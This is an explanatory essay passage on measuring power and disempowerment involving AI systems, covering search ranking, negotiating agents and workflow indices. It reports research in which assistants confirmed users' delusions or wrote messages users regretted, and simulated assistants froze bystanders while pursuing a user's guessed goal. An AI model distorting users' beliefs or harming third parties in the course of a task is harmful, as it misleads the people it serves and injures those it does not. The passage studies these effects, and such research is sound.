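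To measure the loss over time, Oberman subtracts what the person can now expect from what she could have attained at the start without the adviser, judging both by her original preferences. The result has three parts:

loss = damage already done to her situation + guarantee lost − credit for a helpful adviser.

Suppose ε is 0.3 in the example with the two tasks, and the adviser always recommends the hard task. The person has lost a guarantee of 0.3, but she gets a credit of 0.3 because the adviser is in fact helping, so the loss is 0. If the adviser always recommends the easy task, she gets no credit and the loss is 0.3.

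Her guarantee is 0.7 in both cases, because the formula uses the worst messages the adviser could send. Oberman calls this a "normative commitment". It comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is less free if someone could interfere with her at will, even if that never happens. Someone who thinks only actual interference matters would say the person with the helpful adviser has lost nothing. People on the two sides can agree on both figures, 0.7 and 0, but disagree about which one describes her power.

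### Preferences that change along the way

Oberman judges every outcome by the person's original preferences, so the loss index has a fixed standard even if the adviser changes what the person wants. Oberman leaves such changes to later work and cites a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues that treats changing preferences as a problem for AI alignment.

Suppose a reader values an evening with a long article at 10 and an evening with short videos at 6. An AI system recommends mostly videos, and a year later she values the article at 5 and the videos at 9. Choosing videos over the article is 4 worse for her by her first preferences and 4 better by her new ones. Comparing the earlier 10 with the later 9 doesn't resolve the conflict, because the two numbers may not be on the same scale.

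If an observer always uses the original preferences, every change of mind counts as a loss, even one that follows a good argument. If the observer always uses the latest preferences, successful manipulation counts as a benefit, which is the old problem of adaptive preferences. A company could randomly choose which users get the recommendations and, after a year, count how many in each group prefer videos. That would measure the system's influence on preferences without judging whether the change was good, but it would not show whether any reader is worse off.

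Sharma and colleagues try to identify the bad changes. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. The definition therefore compares her with the same person holding accurate beliefs and with her own values intact. Whether a belief is accurate is usually a question of fact, but Lukes found no single answer to the question of which values are authentically a person's own.

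The researchers applied the definition to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so they mostly measured the "potential" for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user handing over moral decisions. A severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

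Some conversations also showed signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written, which they later regretted. These are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets a message may not come back to tell the assistant.

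Asking people whether they were content would have missed much of this. Most of those who adopted false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential were rated positively more often than usual. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of users who send ratings may have changed in that time.

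An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the classification. On a scale with four levels of severity, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because two raters who picked levels at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. (That percentage is not in the paper.)

A value judgement also affects which conversations are counted. Sharma and colleagues excluded users with malicious intentions because they think an assistant should not empower people to do harm. This is sensible for improving an assistant but strange for a neutral measure of power, since a fraudster's power also rises or falls with the quality of the help they get.

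### The system, its user or its operator

In the buyer and seller case, the intermediary's payoff was 1/3 once direct trade became worthless. That figure assumes that an independent company operates the system and can withdraw it. If the buyer or the seller owned the system, there would be only two players, who would need each other and get 1/2 each. The software does the same work in all three cases, so the 1/3 describes the position of the independent company that can withdraw it.

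Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure the operator's power by how much it could change people's behaviour. For a firm that runs a video site, for example, the people might be viewers and the behaviour might be how long they watch a certain kind of video. If z(u) is person u's behaviour under the firm's current system, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f instead, then

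performative power = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

This resembles Dahl's comparison, but it averages over many people and considers everything the firm could do. The reference point is what people do under the current system. An observer does not need a fair price or a competitive market as a benchmark, and does not need to know what the firm wants.

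Hardt and colleagues compare a firm with little performative power to a seller who has to accept the market price. Such a firm can predict what people will do and adapt. A firm with a lot of performative power can also steer people towards behaviour that is more profitable or easier to predict. In their model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can both have a performative power of zero. The Shapley value responds less strongly to competition. If a second, equally good intermediary joins the buyer and the seller when a is 0, the two intermediaries get 1/12 each, so their combined share falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

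In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested the measure on web search. They persuaded 85 people to install a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before the page appeared. Over five months they recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks on the result Google had ranked first fell from 43% to 24%. When the extension moved that result down two places, the result lost more than half its clicks.

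The test imitated conduct for which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros in 2017. Google had moved rival price-comparison services down the page and shown its own in a prominent box. In searches where Google would normally show such a box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with boxes and advertisements. This loss is measured against a page without boxes or advertisements, so it is not directly comparable with the fall from 43% to 24%.

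Google and its critics could accept all these figures without agreeing on which ranking is fair. The measure also avoids the problem with using the normal situation as the reference point. If Google had demoted a site years ago, an observer could still measure how much the site's traffic would rise if Google moved it back.

But the result depends on the list of possible actions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues made only small changes, partly because the Commission had to abandon a similar experiment on Bing after a week, as it had made the search results worse. They therefore present their figures as a lower bound. Google could also remove a site. If the list includes removal, Google's power over the clicks on the first result is 43 percentage points, instead of the 27 points the result lost when the extension moved it down two places. People who consider removal unthinkable will want a different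 list from people who fear it.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), which discusses the same competition case, also shows that the observer has to choose which behaviour to measure. It points out that the case concerned visitors arriving at comparison services, whereas the simplest version of the measure concerns clicks on the search page. The paper leaves investigators to judge whether a given amount of steering is a problem for competition.

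An AI system in an organisation may be one of several agents that pass work along. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) compares four measures of power for this situation. One of its examples has three steps and three agents. Any agent can do the first two steps, but only agent 1 can do the last.

| Measure | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
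|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (how often an agent can act) | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Gatekeeper (how many later steps depend on an agent's step) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gatekeeper index misses the bottleneck because no steps come after the last one. Under the voting indices, a group of agents wins if it can complete the work. Agent 1 can do this alone, and the other two cannot do it without agent 1. The voting indices take much longer to calculate because they require checking every group, and twenty agents form about a million groups.

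The reference point for the voting indices is whether the work gets finished, so the figures depend on which result counts as finishing. Suppose the work consists of paying invoices, and any of the three agents can reject a fraudulent one. If the desired result is a payment, agent 1 has all the power. If it is the rejection of a fraudulent invoice, each agent can bring it about alone, and the Shapley-Shubik index gives each of them 1/3. (The invoices are not in the paper.)

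The model also assumes that every agent acts as soon as it can. An AI agent that automatically makes the last payment would therefore have an index of 1, although it could not refuse to pay. Marino and colleagues deliberately set aside powers that come from an organisation's rules and study only what agents are able to do. That makes the measure more neutral, but it leaves out the manager who could replace the AI agent with another program, and most people would probably call that manager the powerful one.

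### AI agents that bargain for people

People may also bargain with each other through AI agents. Differences between the agents are then a new source of advantage, which several experiments have measured.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents bargained over consumer goods. When buyers had strong agents, sellers with weaker agents earned 9.5% less on average than sellers with strong ones, and sellers who used GPT-3.5, by then an old model, lost up to 14.13%. Because the baseline is a negotiation between two strong agents, the comparison requires no view about fair prices, and it isolates the advantage of having a stronger agent.

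The weaker agent did not necessarily make anyone worse off. Suppose a seller would earn 80 by bargaining in person, 90.5 with a weak agent and 100 with a strong one. (These amounts are invented to match the average.) With the weak agent, she earns 9.5 less than with a strong one but 10.5 more than on her own. Deciding whether she should use the agent requires the 10.5 figure, while the 9.5 figure is more relevant to inequality between rich and poor users.

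*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses zero profit as its reference point in a study of supply contracts. One side made a loss in 22.4% of the deals agreed by the weakest group of models, 0.6% of those agreed by the middle group and none of those agreed by the strongest. Almost everyone can accept zero profit as a standard, since a firm that only wants profit would do better to refuse a contract that loses money. But a deal that gives one side 99% of the profit also meets this standard. In the experiment, some families of models tended to favour sellers and others buyers, so the choice of model could affect how the profit is divided even when neither side makes a loss.

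Some agents hardly respond to their client's position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), one agent bought a house from another. In one version, the buyer's family urgently needed more room and had no other house in view. Its agent had a target price of $225,000 and could go up to $235,000. Some models, including GPT-4o-mini, settled near $225,000 whether their side's position was strong or weak.

This insensitivity affects who has power under the withdrawal definition. Suppose the house is worth $235,000 to the buyer, who has no alternative, and the seller could get $223,000 from somebody else. (Both figures are invented.) At a price of $225,000, the buyer would lose $10,000 if the seller withdrew, and the seller would lose only $2,000 if the buyer did, so the seller has power over the buyer. If the seller's agent used this advantage to raise the price to $229,000, each side would lose $6,000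 and power would be balanced. By this definition, the seller has more power here only because the agents fail to exploit the seller's stronger position.

None of these experiments shows whose power the better agent represents. A merchant with a strong agent gets better terms from a customer with a weak one, but the merchant may rent its agent from a company that can raise the fees or change how the agent bargains. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) says that people with more resources could come to dominate others through their agents. It mentions proposals to remedy this by giving everyone a basic agent or by letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users. A study that counted only what customers lose to merchants would miss this gain for users.

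### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant can help its user at someone else's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in simulated five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals, and an assistant can move the boxes that block the way. The paper measures a version of empowerment, which is how much the bystander's actions reveal about the state of the world three steps later.

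The bystander counts as disempowered if this figure is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened in 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each type of assistant. One version of each assistant tried to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other guessed the user's goal and pursued it.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's guessed goal |
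|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

So a more capable assistant did not always do more damage, and the objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistants pursuing a guessed goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent it.

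These results depend partly on using a random assistant as the reference point. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident. If the reference point were an assistant that does nothing, the bystander would have lost no power. Anyone who calls the trained assistant's inaction disempowering expects something of the assistant, as Lukes expected something of US Steel.

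The random assistant may also partly explain why the figure is only 27%. If that assistant can freeze people, it will sometimes freeze the bystander at random, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no "ground truth" about whom to prioritise. Heitzig and Potham face the same choice when they decide how strongly to protect the least powerful.

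Equal weights can also mean different things. Suppose a robot assists one nurse on a ward with ten patients. If every person has the same weight, the patients together count ten times as much as the nurse, and the robot may hardly help the nurse. If the nurse has the same weight as all the patients together, the robot may block one patient's way whenever that gives the nurse slightly more control. The nurse, the patients and the hospital could agree on every measurement of empowerment and still disagree about how the robot should behave.
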